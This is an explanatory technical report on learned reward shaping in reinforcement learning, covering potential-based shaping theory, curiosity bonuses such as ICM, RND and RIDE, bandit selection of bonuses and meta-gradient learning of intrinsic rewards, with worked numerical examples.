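# Learning reward shaping during reinforcement learning: curiosity bonuses, learned rewards and meta-learned potentials

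## What reward shaping is, and what it means to learn it during training

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each task has a reward that defines success. Shaping adds a second reward, during training only, so that the agent finds good behaviour sooner. Traditionally, a person who knew the task wrote this second reward. The methods covered here, most of them published between 2017 and 2024, learn it while the agent is learning.

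### States, returns and values

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At every step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ and pays a reward R. The odds of each next state depend only on the present state and action; that is what "Markov" means. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

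r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that it is used to keep the sum finite when a task never ends and to make the agent prefer reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

The value of a state under a given policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The optimal value, V*(s), is the highest expected return any policy can achieve from state s, and an optimal policy achieves it in every state.

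As a small example, an agent can step left or right along a corridor of five states, numbered 0 to 4. A left step in state 0 leaves it where it is. Entering state 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, state 3 has optimal value 1, because the reward is one step away. State 2 has value 0.9, state 1 has 0.81 and state 0 has 0.729. State 4 has value 0 because the episode ends there.

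The corridor also has a sparse reward, one that is zero on almost every step. An agent that starts in state 0 with no information can only move at random, and a random walk takes 20 steps on average to reach the goal. That is manageable, but in a corridor ten times as long the average is 1,640 steps. The agent also learns little from its first success. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return it expects after taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves one entry towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′). The first arrival at the goal changes only the entry for stepping right from state 3.

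### Adding a reward, and how it goes wrong

Shaping adds feedback on the steps where the task gives no reward. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping term, but its designers still judge it on R alone. In the corridor, F might be a small reward for every step to the right.

A standard cautionary example comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* had an agent learn both to keep a bicycle upright and to ride it to a particular place. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the shaping feedback rewarded progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to collect that reward by riding in circles without ever arriving. Such a loop yields a net reward whenever the reward for the stretch towards the goal exceeds the penalty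 for the stretch away from it. Murphy gives the example of a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball, which might learn to touch and release it repeatedly instead of playing the game.

The corridor has the same trap. Suppose F pays 0.5 for each step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. In state 3 the agent can enter the goal and receive 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, after which the episode is over. Or it can step back to 2, return to 3, and repeat this forever. The second plan earns 0.5 on every other step:

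0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9³ × 0.5 + 0.9⁵ × 0.5 + … = 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.37

So the best policy for the shaped reward never finishes the task. Further training will not correct this, because the agent is already maximizing the reward it was given.

### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of F that makes such loops worthless. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number for how promising it is, called a potential function, and on each step pay the discounted change in potential:

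F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is then optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. This property is called policy invariance, and it holds no matter how well Φ is chosen.

The proof is one line of cancellation. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the shaping terms, discounted like all other rewards, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains after T steps. The first term approaches 0 in a task that never ends, as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, and setting Φ to 0 at the terminal states removes it in a task that ends. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

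Single steps inside a loop can give positive shaping reward, so Bahrpeyma points out that the phrase people sometimes use for this result, "a loop earns no shaping reward", is too strong. Suppose Φ in the corridor example is the number of the state, with 0 at the end. Stepping from 2 to 3 then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and stepping back gives −1.2. An agent that starts in 3 and shuttles between the two states forever collects a discounted total of −3. An agent that walks straight to the goal also collects −3 in shaping reward, plus the task's reward of 1. The two plans therefore differ by 1, as they did without F.

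Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive linear transformation, any change that is not potential-based may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes something further about the MDP. Every other F is harmful in some task, but it may be harmless in a particular one. For example, a bonus of 0.2 per rightward step is not potential-based, but it is harmless in the corridor, where looping from state 3 is worth about 0.95 and finishing is worth 1.2. The bonus becomes harmful above roughly 0.27. If γ is raised to 0.99, however, even the 0.2 bonus makes the loop worth almost 10. Potential-based shaping is safe without knowing such things about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) later characterised the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies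 of a given task.

### Which potential to choose

The theorem concerns safety. It is silent on whether the agent learns any faster, and that depends entirely on Φ.

The natural candidate is the optimal value function itself, a suggestion that goes back to Ng and colleagues. By definition V*(s) equals the immediate reward plus γV*(s′) when the agent takes a best action, and exceeds it when the agent takes a worse one (on average, if the environment is random). Set Φ = V*, and the shaped reward R + γV*(s′) − V*(s) is therefore 0 for a best action and negative for anything else. In the corridor this gives:

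| State | Φ = V* | Shaped reward, step right | Shaped reward, step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 (stays in 0) |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 4 (end) | 0 | – | – |

Entering the goal also has a shaped reward of 0, because the agent receives 1 from the task and gives up a potential of 1. The agent no longer needs a reward at the goal, because each mistake immediately brings a negative reward, which lets it tell good steps from bad ones without looking ahead. A Q-learner that starts with a table of zeros, always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random will step left at most once in each state. Its first episode therefore lasts at most 11 steps, while the unshaped learner's first episode lasts 20 on average and sometimes far longer.

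Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) make the same point in general terms. With Φ = V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is V* − Φ = 0, and a potential close to V* steers exploration towards good states early. The slides also note that a very poor potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, although it does not change the optimal policy.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping a Q-learner's reward with a potential Φ has the same effect on its updates as adding Φ to its initial Q-values, given the same experience. Wiewiora compares two Q-learners. One starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping term F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as part of its reward. The other receives no shaping but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both learn from the same experience, the second learner's update error also contains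 γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because its estimate for the next state includes Φ(s′) and its estimate for the current state includes Φ(s). The two updates are therefore equal, and by induction they remain equal after any number of steps.

The two learners' tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses by the differences between action values therefore behaves identically in both learners. Such rules include the greedy rule, the variant that occasionally takes a random action, and the softmax rule, which gives higher-valued actions higher probability. For tasks with a table of discrete states, Wiewiora advised starting the table at Φ instead of using shaping.

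Seen this way, a potential is a first guess at the values, so results about initial values also apply to potentials. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in goal-reaching tasks, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem if the initial values are below the true ones, but stays polynomial if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. Wiewiora also noted that the equivalence extends to Sarsa (a close relative of Q-learning) and other temporal-difference methods. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for arbitrary learning rules, for neural networks in place of tables, or for policies that depend on the absolute size of the values. Most of the methods in the following sections use neural networks, so for them the equivalence is a good intuition but isn't guaranteed.

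Using V* as a potential requires knowing V*, and anyone who knows V* has already solved the task. In practice, somebody has to approximate it from expertise or data.

### Learning the shaping term during training

One answer is to start with a rough shaping term, or none, and improve it as the agent gains experience. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) trained an agent on a series of related, fairly easy tasks, from which it learned a predictor of intermediate rewards. This predictor sped up its learning on later tasks without any hand-written shaping function.

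The agent trains on R + F_θ, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the shaping function, such as the weights of a neural network. Bahrpeyma calls this dynamic reward shaping, and his definition requires θ to change in response to new information after training has begun. A shaping reward that only differs from step to step does not qualify. The corridor potential, for example, gives different rewards in states 1 and 3, but the potential itself stays fixed. The definition also excludes methods that discard R and train on a learned reward alone, because they have no task reward to add F to.

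Two loops now run together:

```
INNER LOOP   act with the policy  →  record s, a, s′, R  →  update the policy on R + F_θ


│                              ↑


↓                              │
OUTER LOOP                    evidence about the shaping term  →  update θ, giving a new F_θ
```

The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning on the shaped reward. The outer loop adjusts the shaping function F_θ, and methods differ mostly in the information they use to adjust it. Curiosity methods use the agent's errors in predicting what happens next, not task return, so the bonus fades in familiar parts of the environment. Other methods measure whether the latest F_θ led to a policy with a higher task return, and change θ accordingly. Still others build a potential from the agent's own value estimates or from tasks it met before. θ may change at every step, or only after the policy has trained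 for a while on a fixed F_θ.

The 1999 theorem's guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy may not hold when the shaping term is learned. The theorem assumes a fixed potential, and many learned terms are not derived from a potential at all. A later section covers which guarantees still hold when Φ changes during training.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, question how much human knowledge a learned shaping function replaces. They say that hand-designed potentials are expensive and carry their designers' biases. They cite six papers that instead learn the shaping function while training the agent: Pathak and colleagues (2017), Zou and colleagues (2019), Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), Devidze and colleagues (2022), Yuan and colleagues (2023) and Ma and colleagues (2024). They object that these methods involve "nontrivial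 optimization procedures relying on prior parametric knowledge over the potential function", so the risk of misspecification remains.

A parametric assumption is anything fixed before learning starts that limits which shaping functions the method can learn, such as the features it takes as input, the form of the function, or the weight of the bonus against the task reward. Misspecification is a mismatch between those assumptions and the task that makes the learned signal mislead the agent or slow it down. Suppose that in the corridor the shaping function's only input were whether a state's number is odd or even. States 1 and 3 would then have the same potential for every θ, so an agent in state 2 would earn the same shaping reward for stepping back as for stepping forward. After the report explains how each of the six cited methods works, a later section considers whether their assumptions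 do comparable harm. The oldest of the six, by Pathak and colleagues, rewards the agent for curiosity.

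## Using curiosity and novelty as the shaping signal

Under a sparse reward, an agent learns nothing from the task reward until it reaches the goal by luck. In the meantime, a curiosity bonus rewards it for going where it cannot yet predict what will happen, so nobody needs to know where the goal is. In the corridor, such an agent would soon learn what a step to the right does in states 0 and 1, and then only the states further along would still earn a bonus. The bonus is an intrinsic reward, meaning the system computes it from the agent's own experience, and it takes the place of F in R + F. Because it is not a difference of potentials, the 1999 guarantee does not cover it. A later section describes corrections that stop such bonuses from changing the best policy.

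### Rewarding prediction errors

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained agents that see only images. For these agents, predicting the full next state would mean predicting every pixel, including many that have nothing to do with the task. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps earning a bonus for watching them. They wanted a bonus that depends only on things the agent can control and things that can affect it.

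Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) has three neural networks, which train while the agent acts:

1. An encoder turns the image s into a feature vector φ(s), a list of 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s′) and guesses which action a the agent took between them.
3. A forward model receives φ(s) and a, and outputs φ̂(s′), its prediction of the next feature vector.

The bonus is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a number η:

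F = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the squared term is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

The inverse model is there to train the encoder. If two images differ only in the position of some leaves, that difference gives no clue to the agent's action, so training does not push the encoder to represent it. The inverse model also prevents a shortcut. With the forward loss alone, the encoder could bring the error to zero by mapping every image to the same vector, but then nobody could recover the action from the features. The whole system minimizes

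−λ · (expected total reward) + (1 − β) · L_inverse + β · L_forward

where L_inverse measures how badly the inverse model guesses the action and L_forward is half the squared error above. Pathak and colleagues set β to 0.2 and λ to 0.1. The designer also chooses η and the size and form of the networks.

The main test of the ICM bonus used VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter game Doom. The agent had 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and the game's only reward was 1 for finding it. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, the standard learner A3C never found it, while A3C with the ICM bonus always did. VIME, an earlier exploration bonus based on information gain, scored 46.1% on average, but the comparison is rough because that figure came from another group's paper and used a different learner. From 350 steps away, ICM reached a perfect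 score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since each method had three runs. A version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded at that distance.

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no game reward, and it crossed more than 30% of the first level. It got no further because jumping over a pit required a sequence of 15 to 20 exact key presses. When they moved this agent to the third level, it covered 319 units of distance on average before further training, but only 98 after more training on curiosity. It could not get past one hard point and could already predict everything before it, so the curiosity bonus fell almost to zero and the policy decayed.

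The VizDoom result has held up better than the Mario one. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) reproduced the 100% success rate in VizDoom after about 60 million frames. On Mario, however, a standard learner with no bonus did about as well within a million frames, and adding the ICM bonus to the game's reward slowed learning and lowered the final score.

### The noisy-TV problem

A forward model can make errors because it has too little experience of a place or because the place is random. More experience removes the first kind of error, but the second never goes away. The standard thought experiment is a television showing static, where the agent receives a prediction-error bonus for as long as it watches.

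The size of the effect is easy to compute with invented numbers. Suppose a button switches a television at random to one of two channels, whose feature vectors are (0, 3) and (0, −3). The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the midpoint, (0, 0). A perfectly trained forward model predicts exactly that, and with η = 1 every press of the button pays

½ · (0² + 3²) = 4.5

no matter how often the agent has pressed it. In general the bonus settles at η/2 times the variance of the next feature vector. A small η does not solve this. At η = 0.01 each press pays 0.045, but with γ = 0.99 an agent that presses forever collects 0.045 / (1 − 0.99) = 4.5, more than a task reward of 1 at the end of a maze. This is the loop from the corridor again, with randomness paying for it.

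*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both prediction-error bonuses and the problem of agents being drawn to noise to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. It also credits those papers with the first remedy, which is to reward the decrease in prediction error over time. Static then earns no reward, because predictions of it never improve. Measuring that improvement takes a lot of computation, though, and Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do it.

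ICM still reached a perfect score in VizDoom when static replaced 40% of the agent's view, while the version that predicts pixels did much worse. But the agent had no control over the static, so the static didn't help identify the agent's actions and the encoder could ignore it. If the agent holds a TV remote, the picture on the screen changes only when the agent presses a button. The inverse model can then use the screen to identify the action, so training pushes the encoder to represent the screen. The forward model then has to predict the next picture and can't.

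Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, found mostly encouraging results for prediction error as a bonus. They trained agents in 54 environments on the bonus alone. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because avoiding death is enough to score well in some games. With inverse-model features, the agents collected more game reward than random play in 75% of the Atari games. With features from a network of random, frozen weights, they did so in 70%. One explanation they offered is that game designers lay out games so that new sights and rewards tend to come together.

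Inverse-model features did not protect the agent from distraction by a noisy television. In this experiment, the television was placed in a 3D maze, and the agent had an action that changed the channel. Learning to reach the goal slowed drastically, although the agent sometimes still learned to reach the reward if training ran long enough.

This can happen without a television in the environment. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a forward-error bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves, they made the game repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, no model could predict whether one more step would cross it, so crossing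 kept producing a bonus. The agent scored 400 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without any bonus.

### A prediction problem with no randomness in it

Burda and colleagues had built that agent as a comparison for their own method, random network distillation (RND), which removes the randomness from the question. It has two networks that both read the current observation:

1. The target network f has random weights that never change. It turns an observation into a vector.
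2. The predictor network f̂ trains to give the same vector as f on the observations that the agent has visited.

The predictor's loss and the bonus are the same quantity:

F = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, but it depends only on the observation, so each picture in the invented two-channel example has one correct answer. The predictor can learn both answers, and the bonus for pressing the button falls towards zero. The bonus stays high in unfamiliar places because networks trained by gradient descent tend to do worse on inputs unlike those they trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the digit's share of the training data rose.

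"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and training that fails to find a good fit. Only the first indicates novelty. RND removes the second, and it also removes the third because the designer can choose a target that the predictor can copy. However, the agent can still be drawn to a television screen that never shows the same picture twice, because the pictures remain novel until the predictor has learned to copy the target on such pictures in general.

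Some of the method's settings matter a great deal. A frozen target cannot adapt to a game's brightness or contrast, so Burda and colleagues rescale every input to a standard range, using a running mean and standard deviation. They initialize these statistics with a random agent before training and update them with each batch of experience. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread, since prediction errors differ widely between games and shrink over time. They keep separate value estimates for the two rewards. The bonus return continues after "game over", because otherwise the agent could lose all later novelty bonuses by attempting a risky jump. The task return stops there to keep the agent from repeatedly collecting an early reward and dying. In the final runs, they weighted the task reward at 2 and the bonus at 1, with discount factors of 0.999 and 0.99 respectively.

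They compared three learners on six Atari games with very sparse rewards. All three used PPO, a standard algorithm for training a policy, and the forward-error version differed from RND only in what the predictor had to predict. Most of their experiments ran for almost 2 billion frames. The mean scores at the end of training were:

| Game | No bonus | Forward-error bonus | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
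| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND's score on Montezuma's Revenge was a record in 2018 for agents without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But RND made a large difference in only three of the six games, though in Venture the forward-error bonus did almost as well. In Pitfall!, no learner found any positive reward.

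Burda and colleagues also report that the bonus rarely led the agent to the strategy needed to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which is to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that give an immediate reward. The novelty behind the last doors was too far away to outweigh that reward. The agent also developed an unintended habit of repeatedly jumping over a moving skull and passing between laser gates once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get. Dangerous situations are hard to survive, so they probably stayed rare in its experience and kept earning the bonus.

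### Rewarding change instead of surprise

Both kinds of prediction error shrink with training. This is desirable in a game with a fixed layout, because the agent has little left to discover in places it knows well. Raileanu and Rocktäschel studied environments that a program generates afresh for every episode, so the agent almost never sees the same state twice. In these environments, a novelty bonus poorly distinguishes an important new state from one that merely has a different wall colour. Once the forward model has learned how doors and walls behave in general, its error is low everywhere, even in rooms the agent has never entered.

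Their method, Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration (RIDE), trains an encoder, an inverse model and a forward model with the same losses as ICM. It then ignores the forward model's error and pays for the distance between consecutive feature vectors:

F = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

N_ep(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited s′ in the current episode. The policy uses a separate encoder, and no reward signal trains φ. If one did, the system could raise its own bonus by pushing the feature vectors apart.

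Take one transition with invented vectors: an agent opens a door, and the features change from φ(s) = (1, 0) to φ(s′) = (1, 2). With η = 1, the two bonuses are:

| | ICM | RIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training, forward model predicts (1, 0.5) | ½ · (0² + 1.5²) = 1.125 | 2 / √1 = 2 |
| Late in training, forward model predicts (1, 1.8) | ½ · (0² + 0.2²) = 0.02 | 2 / √1 = 2 |
| Late in training, fourth visit to s′ in this episode | 0.02 | 2 / √4 = 1 |

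ICM stops paying for doors once the forward model understands them. RIDE pays for the first door of every episode as long as training lasts. (For simplicity the example keeps φ fixed, while in practice it changes as the encoder trains.)

Without the square root, this bonus would have the same flaw as the bicycle reward, because an agent could collect it forever by opening and closing a door. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained a version without the count, and the agent went back and forth between two states with very different features. It visited at most 10 different states per episode in a maze of twelve rooms, while the full method reached about 100. An agent rewarded only for visiting states that were rare within the episode solved none of the tasks in that comparison.

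The main experiments used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and balls, in which the agent sees only the squares in front of it. The baselines were ICM, RND, a bonus based on visit counts over all of training, and the learner IMPALA without a bonus. Each ran with five random seeds. IMPALA without a bonus learned none of the tasks. RIDE learned fastest on all of them and was the only method to solve the hardest, where the others had received no reward after more than 100 million frames.

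Another test shows how much of the difference comes from the changing layouts. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained every method on its bonus alone in a maze of ten rooms. When the maze stayed the same, RIDE reached the tenth room, RND and the count bonus the ninth, and ICM the sixth. When every episode had a new maze, RIDE still reached the tenth room, but the count bonus reached only the fourth, RND the third and ICM the second.

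The bonuses may explain why. In a seven-room maze that every method could solve, a trained RIDE agent earned an average of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. A trained ICM agent earned 0.0055, 0.0056 and 0.0052 for the same actions. The ICM bonus was by then nearly constant, so it gave the agent almost no reason to prefer one action over another.

They also built a television for MiniGrid, a ball that takes on a random colour whenever the agent performs a certain action. ICM's performance dropped as the agent stayed with the ball to collect the bonus. The agent with the count bonus took longer to learn, probably because every new colour made a new state. RIDE still learned the task. This is good evidence that RIDE can handle a mild version of the problem. MiniGrid has only six colours, so an agent that stands by the ball soon runs out of new states,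 and N_ep rises. A screen with an endless supply of different pictures could keep N_ep at 1, and RIDE's formula would then still reward each change of picture that the encoder represented.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* notes that visit counts reliably avoid noisy televisions in MiniGrid, but that counting is not feasible in many environments with a large number of unique states. In those environments, a designer has to estimate how common similar states have been, which requires choosing a model of similarity. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) instead trains the encoder to give neighbouring frames similar vectors. In a thought experiment the paper offers as intuition, the vectors for a sequence of random pictures would all move towards the same average, which is easy to predict. The encoder would probably also remove information that changes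 quickly but matters.

RIDE has its own problem, because the large changes it rewards may be bad ones. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested it in a room with moving obstacles, and the agent learned to avoid them even though chasing them earned a large bonus. However, each collision carried a 1-point penalty and ended the episode, so the task reward corrected the mistake immediately, which a sparse reward would not do.

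The designer also has to choose the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tried seven weights between 0.001 and 1. The best was 0.1 for ICM and RND and 0.005 for the count bonus. For RIDE, they used 0.1 on some tasks and 0.5 on the harder ones. Finding such a weight requires training the agent on the task several times.

### Choosing a bonus while the agent trains

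By 2023 a designer had many bonuses to choose from and no good way to tell which would suit a new task. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the task return decide. Their method, AIRS, starts with a fixed pool of bonuses and picks one of them before each batch of experience. In their largest experiment the pool had four members:

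- RE3, which pays for states whose features lie far from those of their nearest neighbours in recent experience
- RISE, a variant of RE3 with a different formula for the distance
- RIDE
- no bonus at all

The choice is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. At update t, AIRS picks the bonus I with the highest value of

Q(I) + c · √(log t / N(I))

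Q(I) is the average task return that the agent's value network estimated over the last W batches that used I. To estimate it, the network needs two outputs, one for the task reward alone and one for the task reward plus the bonus. N(I) is the number of times AIRS has picked I, so the square-root term is larger for bonuses it has rarely tried. As an invented example, suppose c = 0.1 and t = 100, RIDE has Q = 0.50 after 97 picks, and RE3 has Q = 0.45 after 3. RIDE scores 0.52 and RE3 scores 0.57, so AIRS tries RE3 again. AIRS adds the selected bonus to the reward with a weight that shrinks over time.

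Yuan and colleagues tested AIRS on Procgen, a set of sixteen video games with generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million frames and were tested on levels from the full range. The base learner was DAAC, an actor-critic method with separate networks for the policy and the values. AIRS had the best average test score in nine of the sixteen games, including two ties. They estimated a 67% probability that AIRS beats plain DAAC and a 61% probability that it beats IDAAC, a refined version of DAAC. That advantage is modest, but DAAC with any one of the three bonuses alone scored lower over all sixteen games than DAAC with no bonus.

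Much of AIRS's advantage seems to come from being able to switch the bonus off. AIRS used no bonus for 59.3% of training in the game *Miner* and 66.5% in *Ninja*. A version that could select only between RE3 and no bonus also beat RE3 alone.

The selection can also fail. In the game *Leaper*, plain DAAC scored 7.0 on the test levels and AIRS scored 4.2, even though AIRS could choose to use no bonus. The bandit rule credits each bonus with the returns that follow its use, but the policy carries over from one bonus to the next, so a bonus used late gets credit for what the agent learned under earlier ones. The rule may also explore too little. In Yuan and colleagues' published algorithm, every Q starts at 0 and every N at 1. With their setting of c = 0.1, a bonus that AIRS has never tried scores only 0.1 · √(log 2000) ≈ 0.28 even after 2,000 updates. If the estimated return of the first bonus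 stays above that, AIRS never tries the others. This might be why it used only RE3 in *Chaser* and *StarPilot*, though RE3 may simply have been a good choice there.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which bonuses are in the pool, that estimates of task return are unreliable early in training, and that the rule needs many attempts before it can rank its options. The designer still has to set c, W, the starting weight of the bonus, and how fast that weight shrinks. In their MiniGrid experiments, the best starting weight was 20 times larger in an empty room (0.1) than in a small room with a locked door (0.005).

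A signal that changes during training also makes learning harder, because the agent's objective keeps changing. The large-scale study of 2018 gave this as one reason why frozen random features did so well. Bahrpeyma's 2026 survey of twelve families of adaptive reward methods, including intrinsic motivation, still describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner as unresolved. AIRS also switches abruptly between bonuses, each of which drifts gradually, and Yuan and colleagues warn that the bonuses may interfere with each other and cause learning to collapse.

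Unlike ICM, RND and RIDE, AIRS uses the task return to choose its shaping signal, but it can only choose from predefined bonus formulas. If every bonus in the pool rewards the wrong behavior, the best it can do is use none of them.

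## Training the shaping reward by its effect on task return

AIRS uses the task return to choose between bonuses, but it cannot improve any of them. If the shaping term has adjustable parameters, the outer loop can work out how a small change in each one would alter the task return of an agent that trains on the new reward, and adjust the parameters to increase that return. This requires the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of task return taken through the agent's learning step.

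### The optimal reward problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) put reward functions in an evolutionary context, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) defined the optimal reward framework. Evolution favours animals whose built-in rewards, such as the taste of food, lead to evolutionary success, even though the rewards are not the same thing as that success. A designer can similarly choose an agent's reward for how well it leads to the designer's goal.

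Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, give the definition in terms of a particular agent in a particular environment. The optimal intrinsic reward is the one that leads to the highest task return when that agent uses it to learn:

F* = the F that maximizes J(policy the agent reaches by training with F)

Here J is the expected return on the task reward R alone. An agent with unlimited data, memory and computation would not need F, but a good F compensates for the limits of real agents.

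The best F therefore depends on the learner. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right trapped a far-sighted agent in a loop, but the same bonus helps an agent that learns only from the immediate reward of each action. With the task reward alone, this agent cannot learn which way to go in states 0, 1 and 2, because both actions give a reward of 0. With the bonus, a right step gives more reward than a left step in every state, so the agent walks straight to the goal. The optimal reward problem evaluates F by what the learner ends up doing and does not require policy invariance. Zheng and colleagues argue that a designer may want to change the theoretically optimal policy if the agent could never have learned it anyway.

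Early work searched exhaustively through a small set of reward functions. A gradient method followed in 2010, but it worked only for agents that plan by lookahead search and do not learn.

### Deriving the meta-gradient

For an agent that learns, the problem has two levels. Let θ stand for the parameters of the shaping function, as before, and w for those of the policy. (Many of the papers use θ for the policy instead.) The bilevel problem is:

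Outer: choose θ to maximize J(w*(θ))

Inner: w*(θ) = the w that maximizes the return on R + F_θ

Training a policy to completion for every candidate θ would be very expensive. LIRPG, the method of Zheng and colleagues, replaces the inner maximization with a single policy-gradient step. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. For an action a in state s, the step is

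w′ = w + α · G · ∇_w log π_w(a | s)

where α is the step size and G is the return on R + λF_θ from that moment on. The designer sets λ, the weight of the shaping reward. The last factor is the direction in which w must move to make action a more likely.

The outer loop needs the effect of θ on the task return of the new policy. By the chain rule,

∇_θ J(w′) = ∇_w′ J(w′) · ∇_θ w′

The factor ∇_w′ J(w′) is an ordinary policy gradient, computed from the task reward alone. To get ∇_θ w′, differentiate the inner step. The old parameters w count as constants and R does not depend on θ, so only the shaping rewards remain:

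∇_θ w′ = αλ · (∇_θ F₀ + γ∇_θ F₁ + γ²∇_θ F₂ + …) · ∇_w log π_w(a | s)

F₀ is the shaping reward for action a, F₁ is the shaping reward for the next step, and so on. Raising any of them makes action a more likely. The product of the two factors measures whether making action a more likely would raise the task return. If it would, the outer loop raises those shaping rewards, and otherwise it lowers them.

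Strictly, estimating ∇_w′ J(w′) requires a new episode under the new policy. To save data, LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the change in policy with importance sampling, which divides by the probability that the old policy gave each action.

### A two-action example

Suppose each episode consists of one choice between two actions, A and B. The task reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The policy has one parameter w, its preference for A, and chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is a softmax with the preference for B fixed at 0. Training starts at w = 0, so p = 0.5. The shaping function also has one parameter, a bonus η for choosing A. Let α = λ = 1.

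The expected shaped reward is p(1 + η), and its slope with respect to w is p(1 − p)(1 + η). The inner step therefore gives

w′ = 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 + η) = 0.25(1 + η)

With η = 0, the preference becomes 0.25 and the agent chooses A with probability 0.562, which is also its task return. A small rise in η changes this return by

0.562 × 0.438 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0615 per unit of η

The first two numbers give the slope of p at w′, and 0.25 is the effect of η on w′. The derivative is positive, so the outer loop raises η. To check the estimate, we can set η = 1, which gives a preference of 0.5 and raises the task return by 0.060, to 0.622.

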